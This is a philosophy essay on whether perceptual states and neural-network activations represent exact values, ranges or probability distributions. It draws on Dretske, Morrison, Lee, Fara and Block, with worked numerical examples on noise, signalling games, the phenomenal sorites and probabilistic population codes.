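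The way a network uses an activation can also suggest two different ranges for its content. The camera network changes its behaviour at 0.4 and 0.6, but good photographs might require the exposure to stay the same only between 0.42 and 0.58. The wider range is the natural choice if content depends on what the network responds to, and the narrower range if it depends on the conditions in which the response succeeds. With the narrower range, an activation of 0.41 that correctly reflects a brightness of 0.41 would misrepresent the patch as medium bright.

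### Dretske on analogue and digital information

The philosopher Fred Dretske's theory of information distinguishes what an activation carries from what later processing extracts from it. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), he says that a signal carries a piece of information in digital form if it carries nothing more specific about the same thing, and in analogue form if it does. The sentence "There is coffee in the cup" carries that information in digital form, while a photograph of the cup carries it in analogue form because the photograph also shows how much coffee there is and how dark it is.

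Whether a signal carries information in analogue or digital form does not depend on whether a computer stores it in bits. An activation with only 16 possible values can still carry, in analogue form, the information that a patch is medium bright, provided several of those values fall within the medium band. A later unit that is on for medium patches and off for all others would carry the same information in digital form.

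Dretske thinks that sensory experience carries information in analogue form and that cognition converts some of it to digital form. He compares the conversion to a device that reads a speedometer and sounds one of a few tones, each for a whole band of speeds. He thinks that classifying things requires discarding detail in this way. His distinction suggests that the activation in the camera network can be finely graded even though the later unit represents the patch only as medium bright. The network's coarse use of the activation explains the later unit's content, but doesn't show that the activation itself was equally coarse.

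Every signal carries its most specific information in digital form, because it carries nothing more specific. This information is a natural candidate for the activation's own content, but its precision depends on the noise. Dretske holds that a signal carries the information that something is so only if, given the signal, the probability that it is so is 1. If noise never exceeded 0.04, an activation of 0.50 would guarantee a brightness between 0.46 and 0.54, and the range would have definite ends. Bell-shaped noise has no maximum, so in the example only the full range from 0 to 1 has a probability of 1.

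Dretske allows a signal to carry information even when errors are possible in principle, as long as those possibilities aren't relevant. For example, a working doorbell informs people that someone is at the door, even though a fault could ring it. We could similarly treat noise above 0.04 as a malfunction. But we would need a reason to set the limit at 0.04 instead of 0.02 or 0.06, which is the problem of edges again.

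Rounding is different because its error has a maximum. If a noise-free network divides brightness into 16 equal steps and stores 0.406, the brightness must be between 0.375 and 0.4375. The activation carries, in digital form, the information that the brightness is in that range, which has definite ends.

### Sixteen signals

Even when the edges are definite, it may be unclear whether the content is a range or a point. A signalling game of the kind David Lewis introduced in *Convention* (1969) shows why. One part of a network, the sender, receives the exact brightness of a patch and transmits one of 16 signals. Another part, the receiver, uses the signal to estimate the brightness. All brightnesses from 0 to 1 are equally common, there is no noise, and the penalty is the square of the error.

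The receiver's best estimate for each signal is the average of the brightnesses that produce it. The sender's best policy is to choose the signal whose estimate is closest to the actual brightness, so the boundary between two neighbouring signals must be halfway between their estimates. In the best arrangement, the signals divide the scale into continuous cells. A cell of width w contributes w³/12 to the average cost, so the total is

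(w₁³ + w₂³ + … + w₁₆³) / 12

The widths must add up to 1, and the total squared error is smallest when they are equal. For example, replacing two cells of width 0.0625 with cells of 0.05 and 0.075 increases their combined squared error by 12%. The best arrangement is therefore 16 cells, each 0.0625 wide, with estimates at their midpoints. The typical error is about 0.018, the same as the rounding error for 16 steps.

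The sender transmits the seventh signal whenever the brightness is between 0.375 and 0.4375, and the receiver responds to it with 0.406. We could say that the signal represents this whole range, because every brightness in the range produces it, and then it is always accurate. We could also say that it represents the midpoint, because the receiver uses that value, and then it is almost always slightly wrong. Both descriptions are consistent with when the sender transmits the signal, how the receiver responds and how well the two perform, so we can't use these facts to decide which is correct.

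Changing the penalty for errors can change how the receiver should respond to a signal without changing the signal's causes or the information it provides about the brightness. Suppose the penalty is proportional to the size of the error, and is three times as large for overestimates as for underestimates of the same size. Sixteen equal cells are still the best arrangement, but the receiver should now respond with the value a quarter of the way up each cell. Its response to the seventh signal falls from 0.406 to 0.391. If the signal's content is the value the receiver uses, then penalizing overestimates more heavily has changed what the signal represents.

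This is a reason to prefer the cell. A defender of point content could reply that the signal still represents 0.406 and the receiver uses a lower value out of caution. But the receiver in this game only responds to the signal, so it has no separate estimate to be cautious about. The reply would be more convincing in a network where several parts used the same signal and only one adjusted it for how bad different mistakes would be.

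The cells also depend on how common different brightnesses are. If most patches were dark, the arrangement that minimizes squared error would have narrower cells at the dark end, much as Cacioli's language models distinguish small numbers more finely than large ones. A signal's content would then depend on both the brightness scale and the environment for which the code developed.

### The colour between two experiences

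Noise removes the simple connection between the cells and their causes. Morrison (2012) introduces the problem in *Colour in a Physical World* with the example of a jeweller's scale. The scale displays "tiny" for a measurement of up to 10 milligrams, "small" for 10 to 11, "large" for 11 to 12, and "huge" for anything above 12. Its owner wants each word to stand for the weights that reliably produce it. But a stone of exactly 11 milligrams will produce "small" and "large" equally often, each slightly less than half the time because noise occasionally produces "tiny" or "huge". No word reliably appears, so on this account the stone is not tiny, small, large or huge.

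Morrison argues that colour experience works in the same way. In a series of numbered greys, grey 256 might reliably cause one experience and grey 343 another. As the colour changed from grey 256 to grey 343, the first experience would become less common and the second more common. At some grey between them, say grey 300, the two would be equally common, and there would be a small chance of a third experience. Grey 300 would therefore always cause some experience, but no particular experience more than half the time.

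Morrison and Anderson (2011), in *Visual Noise Due to Quantum Indeterminacies*, prove that even an observer with a perfect visual system could not avoid this, given certain assumptions. The number of photons that arrive in a limited time varies randomly, so the probability of each experience changes smoothly with the light's average intensity, and every experience always has some chance of occurring. When the first experience's probability has fallen to exactly 50%, the second's must still be below 50%, because a third experience takes up part of the remainder. So there must be a stretch of intensities where neither reaches 50%. The proof assumes at least three possible experiences, a limited time for each measurement, and colours as finely divided as the physical differences in light.

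This is a problem for the principle that an experience represents exactly those colours that reliably cause it. Suppose the first experience represents charcoal and the second represents ash. According to the principle, grey 300 belongs to neither, so no experience represents it, even as part of a range, and people would always misperceive a grey 300 wall as charcoal or ash. Yet when we look at a strip that shades gradually from ash to charcoal, the colours seem to follow each other without gaps. Morrison concludes that the principle conflicts with how experience presents the relations between colours.

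Lowering the required reliability below 50% removes the gap but creates an overlap, so grey 300 would be both charcoal and ash. In experience, any two ash-coloured things seem more alike than an ash-coloured thing and a charcoal one. This is no longer true if one thing can be both.

The size of these gaps and overlaps is easy to calculate for a network that rounds the noisy brightness activation to 16 values. A brightness of 0.4375, the boundary between two steps, produces each of the neighbouring values 49.9% of the time.

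| Required reliability | Result for neighbouring contents |
|---|---|
| Just over 50% | A gap of about 0.0001 |
| 75% | A gap of about 0.028, so about 45% of brightnesses are in gaps |
| 95% | No brightness reliably produces any value |
| 25% | An overlap of about 0.027 |

At a 95% threshold, nothing qualifies, because even a brightness in the middle of a step produces the corresponding value only 88% of the time. A finer number format lowers this percentage. In bfloat16, a brightness of 0.75 produces its most common activation only about 8% of the time. A theory based on reliable causes would have to group many activations together before it could assign them any content, and it would have to justify its choice of grouping. Morrison notes that a continuous set of experiences would also have to be divided into groups.

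### What the argument does to theories based on reliable causes

Many philosophers have tried to explain what a mental state represents by what causes it. Such theories are attractive partly because they would let us derive content from measurable facts. Byrne and Hilbert (2003), in *Color realism and color science*, give a simplified version, in which a symbol in the brain refers to a property if instances of that property cause the symbol to occur. They find none of these theories convincing, and none detailed enough to settle what colour experiences represent. Morrison's argument shows that even if we know every probability, the facts about reliable causes don't divide colours as we would expect.

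Morrison considers nine replies. One is that grey 300 is not a colour, but a wall painted grey 300 would always look coloured. Another is that grey 300 reliably causes a "charcoal-or-ash" experience, but it seems that someone could have such an experience only by having a charcoal experience or an ash experience. A third is that it is indeterminate which range of colours an experience represents. Morrison objects that people seem to know which colour they are experiencing, and they couldn't if there were no definite answer.

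Morrison says the simplest reply is to give up the idea that colours must have the structure that experience presents. This is easier to accept for a network, because we have no introspective evidence that the brightnesses it represents fill the scale without gaps. But it would still be strange if a network misrepresented nearly half of all brightnesses just because we had required 75% reliability.

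A better rule might assign each brightness to the content of whichever stored value it produces most often. The contents would then meet at the boundaries between steps, with ties only at the boundaries themselves, and would match the cells in the signalling game. Under this rule, not every brightness in a state's content would reliably cause that state. A patch with a brightness of 0.43, for example, belongs to the step below 0.4375 but produces the next value about 35% of the time, and on those occasions the network would misrepresent it. These errors would be concentrated near the boundaries, as we would expect from a noisy classifier.

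### Exact on one scale and coarse on another

Whether a content counts as exact also depends on the scale we use. A surface's reflectance is the proportion of light it reflects at each wavelength. Two surfaces with very different reflectances can look exactly the same colour in a given light, because human colour vision relies on only three types of receptor, and the light from both surfaces can have the same effect on all three.

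Byrne and Hilbert call a colour determinate if normal human observers in normal conditions can't distinguish by colour any two things that appear to have it. They identify each determinate colour with a type of reflectance, which includes all the reflectances that match in colour. An experience of a determinate colour is as exact as possible on the scale of human colours but coarse on the scale of reflectances, because indefinitely many reflectances would make it accurate.

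Morrison divides colours more finely. Hummingbirds can distinguish shades of grey that people can't, and for any two surfaces that reflect light differently, there could be a creature that reliably detects the difference. If all these creatures see colours, the most specific colours must be as finely divided as the ways of reflecting light, and no human experience represents a fully determinate colour. Byrne and Hilbert could agree with Morrison about what each creature can discriminate and still disagree about whether human experiences of colour are fully determinate.

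Brightness in a network has the same ambiguity. Suppose a camera calculates brightness by averaging the light at two wavelengths. In white light, a surface that reflects 80% at the first and 20% at the second has a brightness of 0.50, and so does one that reflects 20% and 80%. The content "exactly 0.50" specifies a single point on the brightness scale but leaves open which surface is present. Conversely, "medium bright" covers a range of the brightness scale but is fully specific on a scale with only dark, medium and bright.

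We therefore have to choose a scale before asking whether an activation represents a point or a range. If we choose brightness, we still have to decide whether an activation of 0.50 misrepresents a patch with a brightness of 0.52. The uncertainty between these two values comes from noise, which a network can reduce by averaging. But averaging can't distinguish the two surfaces in white light, because the camera discards the difference between them before the noise enters. A redder or bluer light could reveal the difference by making one surface brighter than the other.

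## Imprecise qualities as regions, and series of indistinguishable shades

The qualities of experience, like contents, could be modelled as points or as ranges. Psychologists and philosophers often describe these qualities with a quality space, a map in which each quality is a point and the distance between two points represents how different the qualities are. The usual map for colour has dimensions of hue, saturation and brightness, and places orange closer to red than to blue. Researchers have proposed similar maps for pain, smell, hearing and the experience of time.

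### Building the map from discrimination

In *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, Rosenthal (2025) argues that we can informatively describe what seeing red is like, even to someone who has never seen it, by giving its position among other qualities. Many people think this is impossible, but Rosenthal argues that it seems so only if we try to describe one quality at a time. However, most recent quality spaces rely on people's introspective judgements of how similar their experiences are, which Rosenthal considers unreliable. People judge the properties of objects more accurately than they judge their own experiences, and nobody can check independently which quality a person has or whether it is the same on two occasions.

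Rosenthal proposes using just noticeable differences between stimuli instead. An experimenter starts with any colour, changes it by the smallest amount the observer can detect, and repeats this in every direction until further changes make the stimulus imperceptible. The observer doesn't have to describe any experience, or even perceive the stimuli consciously. Rosenthal takes the result to be a map of mental qualities because he thinks people can discriminate two stimuli only by perceiving them with different qualities.

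Block's example of the guitar strings casts doubt on this assumption, because the beats reveal a difference in pitch that a listener can't otherwise hear. The method also doesn't settle how many qualities there are. In the earlier brightness example, with noise of 0.02, about 52 just noticeable differences fit on the scale if the criterion is 75% correct answers, and about 21 if it is 95%. The number of qualities an observer experiences surely doesn't depend on which criterion the experimenter chooses.

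Intermediate stimuli create another problem. Suppose two patches are one and a half just noticeable differences apart. The observer can discriminate them, so on Rosenthal's assumption they produce different qualities. The observer can't discriminate a patch midway between them from either one, but that patch can't share a quality with both. Rosenthal accepts that such failures occur occasionally, and says scientists have standard ways to adjust for irregularities in very fine measurements. But these failures are systematic, because the same thing happens with any two stimuli between one and two just noticeable differences apart.

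### From points to regions

Lee objects that the standard map can't represent an imprecise quality. A point has one exact hue, saturation and brightness, so any point we chose for the red at the edge of vision would be too specific. Adding a fourth coordinate for precision wouldn't help, because the quality would still need a single hue, and the map couldn't show an experience as exact in hue but imprecise in brightness. It also couldn't show that a colour experience and a sound experience are equally precise, because they belong to different spaces.

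Lee keeps the space of points but represents each quality by a region, or set of points, in that space. A larger region represents a less precise quality. Size means length in a one-dimensional space, area in two dimensions and volume in three. Perhaps nobody could have a quality as exact as a single point. Lee compares such points to values of mass that no combination of particles has, but which physicists still include because a continuous scale is simpler to work with.

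Some regions may not correspond to any possible quality. Lee describes three constraints that a theory could impose, without choosing between them:

- Connectivity requires each region to be in one piece. This excludes a quality that represents something as either crimson or aquamarine and nothing else.
- Convexity requires the straight line between any two points in a region to stay inside it. This also excludes a crescent.
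- Uniformity requires each region to be a ball, which contains all the points within a certain distance of a centre. This excludes an experience that is exact in hue but loose in brightness, which some people may find too restrictive. A weaker rule could allow ellipsoids.

On a single dimension such as brightness, all three constraints allow only unbroken intervals. Stazicker replied to Block that a band of lengths has a unity that a list of separate shapes lacks, and connectivity captures part of this reply. But a network's states could easily violate connectivity. For example, noise in the repeating number code that Kantamneni and Tegmark found could produce a state compatible with 42, 52 and 62 but not with 47. If connectivity holds for all experiences, no experience could have that content, even if the network used it well.

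### Measuring similarity between regions

Suppose three grey patches, a, b and c, produce brightness qualities with these regions:

A = 0.40–0.48, B = 0.46–0.54, C = 0.52–0.60

We need a distance between regions that is zero when the qualities are the same and positive when they differ. The distance between the nearest points of A and B is zero because the regions share points, even though the qualities differ. The average distance between their points doesn't work either, because it would put A about 0.027 away from itself.

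Lee's solution is to treat the shared and unshared parts differently. Let μ be the size of a region, avg the average distance between the points of two regions, and B\A the part of B outside A. The qualitative distance is

qual(A, B) = [avg(A, B\A) × μ(B\A) + avg(B, A\B) × μ(A\B)] / μ(A ∪ B)

In the example, the part of B outside A runs from 0.48 to 0.54, so it is 0.06 long. Its average distance from A is 0.07. The part of A outside B has the same length and average distance, and the two regions together cover 0.14. The formula therefore gives (0.07 × 0.06 + 0.07 × 0.06) / 0.14, or 0.06. When two regions share no points, the formula reduces to the average distance between them, which is 0.12 for A and C.

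Two qualities can also be alike in how precise they are. A precise blue is like a precise green in a way that it isn't like an imprecise green. Lee measures this with a ratio:

prec(A, B) = size of the smaller region / size of the larger region

Lee prefers a ratio to a difference because two very small regions could never differ much in size, although one might be twice as precise as the other. He calls this measure a metric, the mathematical term for a distance, but a distance would be 0 for equally precise qualities, whereas this ratio is 1 and approaches 0 as their precision diverges. Subtracting the ratio from 1 solves this, which matters if someone wants to add the two measures to get an overall dissimilarity. Lee mentions that possibility but doubts it has an objective basis.

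The two measures are not completely separate. The intervals 0.40–0.60 and 0.48–0.52 have the same centre and a precision ratio of 0.2, but their qualitative distance is still 0.048 because most of the wider interval lies outside the narrower one.

Lee's last measure is the degree of overlap, which divides the size of the shared part by the average size of the two regions:

overlap(A, B) = μ(A ∩ B) / ½[μ(A) + μ(B)]

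| Patches | Qualitative distance | Precision ratio | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0.06 | 1 | 0.25 |
| b and c | 0.06 | 1 | 0.25 |
| a and c | 0.12 | 1 | 0 |

### Matching patches that lead to a mismatch

In *Triangulating How Things Look*, Morrison describes a man named Jonah who compares three red paint chips, two at a time, against the same white background. He can't tell the first from the second or the second from the third, but he can tell the first from the third. Philosophers call this a phenomenal sorites, after the ancient paradox in which taking away one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap.

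Jonah's results contradict three assumptions taken together: that chips he can't tell apart look exactly the same colour, that a chip looks the same whichever chip is beside it, and that looking the same is transitive. Transitivity here means that if one chip looks the same as a second, and the second looks the same as a third, then the first looks the same as the third.

Farkas (2006), in *Indiscriminability and the Sameness of Appearance*, gives a reason to question the first assumption. Failing to tell two things apart means lacking evidence that they differ, and we can lack that evidence even when they appear different. For example, suppose someone sees a teacup at one o'clock and by two o'clock has completely forgotten it and is hallucinating monsters. They then have no evidence that the two experiences differ, although the experiences are nothing alike.

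Lee's model explains how the first assumption could be false even without forgetting. Patches a and b produce different qualities, but both qualities are compatible with a brightness of 0.47, so an observer who takes the experiences at face value can't be sure that the patches differ. Likewise, b and c could both have a brightness of 0.53. No brightness fits both a and c, so the observer can be certain that those two differ. This reasoning assumes that the experience presents each patch separately. If it also presented b as brighter than a, as Papineau's difference detector would allow, the observer could be certain that a and b differ too.

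Lee calls two stimuli strongly discriminable if their regions share no points, and weakly discriminable if their regions partly overlap. The observer's discriminatory grain is the largest number of regions that fit in the space without overlapping. For intervals 0.08 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, the grain is 12.

Strong indiscriminability is not transitive, as the three patches show. Lee says that weak indiscriminability is transitive, but this doesn't follow from his definition. A much brighter patch, d, with the region 0.80–0.88, provides a counterexample. Its region doesn't partly overlap with that of a or b, so by the definition d is weakly indiscriminable from both, but a and b are weakly discriminable from each other. Lee's claim is true if "weakly discriminable" means having different regions, because weak indiscriminability then means having the same region, which is transitive.

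He also suggests a formula for how likely an observer is to match a with b and b with c but not a with c:

p ≃ overlap(A, B) × overlap(B, C) × [1 − overlap(A, C)]

He leaves open whether the result is proportional to the probability or only increases with it. For the three patches, the result is 0.25 × 0.25 × 1, or about 0.06. It is low because neighbours that overlap by only a quarter will often seem different. The puzzle is more striking in a longer series, such as twelve patches spaced 0.008 apart, where neighbours overlap by 0.9 but the first and last patches don't overlap at all.

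### Whether looking the same is transitive

Fara (2001), in *Phenomenal continua and the sorites*, defends the transitivity of looking the same. She argues that if two things look the same and one looks red, the other does too. This seems too obvious to deny, but it would be false if thirty patches led from red to orange and each looked the same as its neighbours.

She had developed much of the argument in her doctoral thesis, *The Phenomena of Vagueness* (1997), written under the name Delia Graff. When people compare patches in pairs, the middle patch may look different beside different neighbours. When they see the whole series at once, neighbouring patches may look different without anyone noticing. The hour hand of a clock seems to stand still, but after five minutes people suddenly realise that it looks to be in a new place. Fara thinks a sudden new belief explains this better than a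 sudden change in how the hand looks.

The thesis also discusses an imaginary observer with extremely coarse vision, introduced by the philosopher Michael Dummett. In Fara's version, this observer can't distinguish the positions of clock hands less than 90 degrees apart. Suppose translucent red, yellow and blue hands point to twelve, two and four o'clock, respectively. If looking the same were not transitive, the yellow hand could look to be in the same place as each of the others, while those two looked to be in different places. The observer would then see orange where yellow coincided with red and green where it coincided with blue, so the yellow hand would look to be in two places at once. Fara concludes that such an observer is impossible, and that human vision can't work this way on a finer scale either.

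Fara's argument doesn't count against Lee's model. If the regions for the three positions only partly overlap, the yellow hand doesn't look to be in exactly the same place as either of the others. Lee can agree that looking the same is transitive. On Fara's account, people fail to distinguish neighbours because they overlook a difference in how the things look, whereas on Lee's it is because the experience itself leaves open whether the things differ.

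Fara's position implies that either colour never really appears to change continuously, or people have infinite powers of discrimination. If human powers are finite, she prefers to give up continuity, and suggests that a spectrum might really look like a million narrow stripes. De Clercq and Horsten (2004), in *Perceptual indiscriminability*, reply that she misunderstands what a continuous change in appearance would be. On their account, finite powers of discrimination and a plausible physical assumption together imply that such changes are possible.

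Regions offer another way to combine continuity with finite discrimination. As a patch gets brighter, an interval 0.08 wide could slide smoothly up the scale. The patch's look would change continuously, yet at most 12 looks could be certain to belong to different brightnesses. But the intervals would have exact edges, so a quality that starts at 0.4600 would differ from one that starts at 0.4601, even if the difference affected nothing the observer believed or did. Stazicker's objection to experiences of exact lengths would apply equally to exact edges.

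### Settling the matter with a third sample

Perhaps Jonah should instead infer that the first two chips looked different all along, since the third matches the second but not the first. Morrison calls this the triangulation view. It preserves transitivity, and it seems to preserve the idea that people can find out how things look to them, as long as they look at enough other things.

Dummett had argued that the triangulation view implies that observers can detect implausibly small differences. Morrison explains the argument using Eve, who can't distinguish places less than a millimetre apart. If two places are a nanometre apart, and a third is just under a millimetre from one and just over a millimetre from the other, then on this view Eve could discover the nanometre difference by comparing each with the third. Morrison accepts that something must be wrong with the view, but says that this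 argument doesn't explain what, and he offers noise as the explanation.

He compares Jonah's task to sorting coins by whether they are biased towards tails. The closer a coin is to fair, the more flips it takes to sort it reliably. A coin that lands heads 40% of the time needs about 100 flips before its expected result is two standard errors away from an even split, and a coin that lands heads 49% of the time needs about 10,000. Any limit on the number of flips therefore leaves some coins that nobody can sort reliably.

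A third chip helps Jonah only if he knows that he can discriminate it from one of the original chips but not from the other. If the original chips are very similar, the range of suitable colours is very narrow. For example, if two chips differ in brightness by 0.001 and each look has noise of 0.02, the third chip's brightness must lie in a band about 0.001 wide. Jonah would have to average about 1,600 independent looks to reduce the standard error to half that width, and four times as many if the difference were half as large. Whatever the time limit, some pairs will be too similar for him to determine whether they differ. Morrison says the problem affects any decision-maker, including a machine.

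Third samples can still help people detect larger differences. Morrison imagines a numbered series of reds in which people could distinguish red 264 from red 223 directly and from red 244 only by using other samples, but couldn't distinguish it from red 245 at all. His conclusion is about what people can know, so it doesn't show that the pairs they can't distinguish even with other samples look the same. It is also about how objects look, and he allows that it may not apply to Nelson Goodman's similar proposal about the qualities of experiences themselves, because noise might not interfere with people's access to those qualities.

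### Imprecise qualities or noisy exact ones

Because the phenomenal sorites arises even for people's finest discriminations, Lee concludes that even the sharpest human qualities are best represented by regions. Benj Hellie had argued in 2005 that colour perception represents colours inexactly, and that this makes indiscriminability non-transitive. Pelling (2008), in *Exactness, inexactness, and the non-transitivity of perceptual indiscriminability*, agrees that it is non-transitive but thinks Hellie did not establish that colour perception is inexact. Pelling argues that certain experiences could plausibly be either exact or inexact, and that indiscriminability would be non-transitive in both cases. If so, we can't infer from the non-transitivity whether those experiences are exact.

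A calculation supports this. Suppose an observer has exact but noisy experiences, like Achilles. Each look at a patch produces one exact brightness, which varies around the true value with bell-shaped noise (standard deviation 0.02). To avoid calling identical patches different, the observer reports a difference only when two experienced values are more than 0.08 apart. If patches a, b and c have true brightnesses of 0.44, 0.50 and 0.56, the observer matches a with b 76% of the time, matches b with c equally often, and distinguishes a from c 92% of the time. If the observer looks again for each comparison, all three results occur together, giving the complete sorites pattern, in about 53% of attempts, even though every experience is exact.

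Suppose instead that each look produces an interval extending 0.04 on either side of the same noisy value, and that the observer reports a difference only when two intervals don't overlap. Two intervals don't overlap exactly when their centres are more than 0.08 apart. This observer therefore gives the same answer as the first on every trial, so we can't tell from their answers whether the experiences are exact or imprecise.

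Imprecise experiences can also occur without a sorites. Suppose a noise-free network rounds brightness to 16 steps and matches two patches only when it stores the same value for both. It would match 0.40 with 0.43 but not 0.43 with 0.45, even though the second pair is closer. Storing the same value is transitive, so no series of patches could produce a sorites. An observer such as Zagreus could have such coarse experiences, each covering a separate band of colours. To produce a sorites, the system needs noise, overlapping regions, or a rule that tolerates small differences between stored values.

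Noise also complicates Lee's proposal for measuring regions. He suggests comparing an imprecise quality with a series of precise ones, and counting how often an observer is unsure whether two stimuli differ. More frequent uncertainty would indicate a larger region. But if signals from the edge of the visual field are noisier, observers would be unsure more often there even if their experiences were exact. An experimenter would have to measure the noise separately and allow for it.

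Repeated looks might help separate the two explanations. Averaging four independent looks would halve the noise in the example to 0.01. An observer with exact experiences could then lower the criterion from 0.08 to 0.04 and distinguish a from b 92% of the time. An observer whose experiences always covered a band 0.08 wide might not improve. A lack of improvement would be some evidence of imprecision, provided the noise was independent across looks. Improvement would be harder to interpret, because an imprecise experience might also become narrower as the visual system gathered more information.

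It is also unclear whether the way something looks belongs to a moment or to a longer stretch of experience. Morrison says that the qualities of experience fluctuate constantly, as people can notice by closing their eyes and attending to what they see. A wall still looks one steady colour, so he thinks its look depends on how these qualities fluctuate over time. The wall's steady look could then cover a range of shades even if the quality at every moment were exact.

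## Probabilistic content, confidence and blur

A range includes some values and excludes the rest, without making any of the included values more probable than the others. A state with probabilistic content would instead represent a probability distribution over the values. For the earlier activation of 0.50, the distribution would include both the range that is right 68% of the time and the one that is right 95% of the time, so nobody would have to choose one of them as the state's content.

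It is harder to say when such a state is accurate. If a forecaster gives rain a probability of 70% and the day is dry, the forecast wasn't simply wrong. We can check whether it rains on about 70% of the days when the forecaster gives that figure, but this tests many forecasts together. In *Perceptual Confidence*, Morrison (2016) argues that experiences assign degrees of confidence, and accepts that there are often no objective facts about when such an experience is accurate. A representationalist who agreed would have to define content by something other than accuracy conditions.

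The philosopher Gross asks whether the probabilities in perceptual processing are part of what a state represents or part of the attitude toward it. Someone can be 70% sure that it will rain, for example, without having any belief about probabilities. If the probabilities belong to the attitude, two experiences could represent the same brightness with different confidence. A representationalist who explained what experiences are like by their content alone couldn't account for any resulting difference between the two.

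### Encoding a distribution in many neurons

*Is perception probabilistic?* (Rahnev, Block and colleagues, 2021) presents both sides of a debate about whether the brain represents probability distributions. The neuroscientists Janneke Jehee and Rachel Denison argue that it does, and Ned Block and the psychologist Dobromir Rahnev argue against them. Jehee and Denison start from the fact that the response of a group of neurons is usually compatible with many stimuli, some more likely than others.

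Suppose a group of neurons responds to brightness. Each neuron responds most to one preferred brightness, and its average response falls off on either side in a bell shape with a standard deviation w. Let cᵢ be the preferred brightness of neuron i, and rᵢ the number of spikes (electrical pulses) it fires. If the preferred values are evenly spaced and close together, and the spike counts vary independently like counts of random events, the distribution over brightness is also bell-shaped, with

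mean = Σ rᵢcᵢ / Σ rᵢ

variance = w² / Σ rᵢ

These formulas assume that all brightnesses are equally common and that the patch isn't close to either end of the scale.

If w is 0.1 and the neurons with preferred values of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 fire 1, 6, 11, 6 and 1 spikes, the mean is 0.50. With 25 spikes in total, the standard deviation is 0.1/√25, or 0.02. If the light dims and the middle three neurons fire only 1, 2 and 1 spikes, the mean is still 0.50 but the standard deviation rises to 0.05. The centre of the activity indicates the brightness, and the total amount of activity indicates how uncertain that estimate is. Neuroscientists call this a probabilistic population code.

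An outside observer who knows how the neurons respond can calculate this distribution, but the brain may not use it. Jehee and Denison therefore call a representation probabilistic only if the distribution is a function of the neurons' response and later stages of processing can use the information in it.

### Explicit and implicit uncertainty

A network can meet this standard very directly if engineers give it one output, μ, for its estimate of the brightness and another, v, for the variance of its error. During training, the penalty for a patch of brightness s is

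(s − μ)² / 2v + ½ ln v

The first term penalizes errors heavily when v is small, and the second penalizes a large v. The average penalty is lowest when v equals the average squared error. For example, if the typical error is 0.02, the average penalty is −3.41 when v corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.02, −2.61 for 0.01, and −3.09 for 0.04. The network therefore learns to increase v for dim or grainy images and reduce it for clear ones.

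Later processing can use v to weight the estimate. Suppose one camera gives an estimate of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and another gives 0.56 with a standard deviation of 0.04. If the network weights each estimate by the reciprocal of its variance, the first counts four times as much as the second, and the combined estimate is 0.512.

If a network has only a noisy estimate, its uncertainty is implicit, like a kitchen scale's margin of error. Researchers can show the network the same patch a thousand times and find that its estimates have a standard deviation of 0.02, but nothing in the network represents that number. If the noise doubled, the network would use the next activation exactly as before. The network with two outputs represents its uncertainty explicitly, and that representation can be wrong, for example if it gives a standard deviation of 0.01 when its errors are typically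 0.02.

People seem to make mistakes of this kind. *Humans use underestimates of auditory spatial and temporal uncertainty for perceptual inference* (2025) reports that people underestimate how uncertain their hearing is about where and when sounds occur. Olawole-Scott and Yon (2023), in *Expectations About Precision Bias Metacognition and Awareness*, argue that expectations can bias people's estimates of how reliable their senses are. Such errors suggest that the brain has an estimate of its uncertainty that is separate from the noise.

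Noise could also signal uncertainty if another part of the system measured it. *Representation of visual uncertainty through neural gain variability* (2020) proposes that the variability of neurons' responses represents uncertainty about the stimulus. This variability is greatest when there is no stimulus and declines as contrast or attention increases. In a network, if 100 units carried the same brightness with independent noise of 0.02, a later unit could estimate that noise from the spread of their activations. An estimate from a single presentation would usually be within about 0.0014 of the true value.

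Rahnev and Block think that sensitivity to uncertainty is too common to show that a system represents probabilities. They imagine a single-celled organism with two sensors, which approaches when the sum of the sensors' outputs passes a threshold. One sensor detects a molecule from food, and the other detects a molecule that happens to be more concentrated when the first sensor is more reliable. The organism behaves as though it approaches only when it is sure food is there, but it has no model of where food might be, and nothing in it obeys the laws of probability.

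They suspect that human perception consists of a best guess plus a measure of uncertainty, such as "green apple" with one uncertainty value for the colour and another for the kind of object. This resembles what the network with two outputs produces, and they don't count it as probabilistic in the strict sense. The network's training gives some reason to disagree. Apart from a constant, the penalty above is the negative logarithm of the probability density that a normal distribution with mean μ and variance v gives to the true brightness, so we can interpret the two outputs as specifying that distribution. Even if they specify only an estimate and its reliability, the network still represents its uncertainty, which a noisy activation alone doesn't clearly do.

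### Decoding uncertainty from the brain

Block (2018), in *If perception is probabilistic, why doesn't it seem probabilistic?*, describes a 2015 experiment by Ruben van Bergen and colleagues. Participants in a brain scanner saw grids at random orientations and rotated a bar to match each one. The researchers decoded each grid's orientation from activity in early visual areas and measured how uncertain the orientation was given that activity.

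This decoded uncertainty predicted behaviour in three ways. It was higher for oblique grids than for horizontal and vertical ones, which people judge more accurately. When the same orientation was repeated, it predicted how precisely participants responded. People's judgements of orientation are also biased towards oblique angles, and this bias was stronger when the decoded uncertainty was higher. The last result suggests that the visual system tracks its own uncertainty and relies more on its biases when the evidence is poor. Jehee and Denison add that the best estimate did not change with uncertainty, so it could not have guided these adjustments, and that differences in stimulus contrast could not explain them either.

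*Motion direction is represented as a bimodal probability distribution* (2023) reports a similar relation for the direction of motion. Decoded uncertainty predicted how much people's responses varied, even after a statistical model allowed for differences between participants and between oblique and other directions (coefficient 5.93, 95% interval 1.98 to 9.96). The data were 157 times more probable if the relation existed than if it didn't (the Bayes factor). Head movements, eye position and the overall strength of the brain signal did not explain the result.

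The decoded distributions in this study also had two peaks. The researchers had proposed that the brain combines signals about velocity with signals about orientation. Upward and downward motion both follow a vertical line, so orientation alone can't distinguish them and could produce a second peak in the opposite direction. An estimate and a variance can't describe a distribution with two peaks. Jehee and Denison therefore think future experiments should test whether later stages of processing can use distributions that aren't bell-shaped.

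Block accepts van Bergen's results but thinks that "cortical uncertainty" could just as well be the degree of competition between neurons that favour different orientations. He compares the brain to pea plants in an experiment that divided their roots between two pots, one with a constant supply of nutrients and one with a variable supply. The plants grew more roots in the constant pot when nutrients were plentiful and more in the variable pot when they were scarce. They responded to uncertainty without a nervous system, and nobody has found anything in them that represents uncertainty.

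The disagreement is partly about what representation requires. If representing uncertainty only requires that later processing use information about it, the experiments are good evidence that the brain represents uncertainty. They are not good evidence if representation requires a separate state whose function is to stand for a probability. On either standard, the experiments don't show whether uncertainty is part of conscious experience, a question Jehee and Denison set aside.

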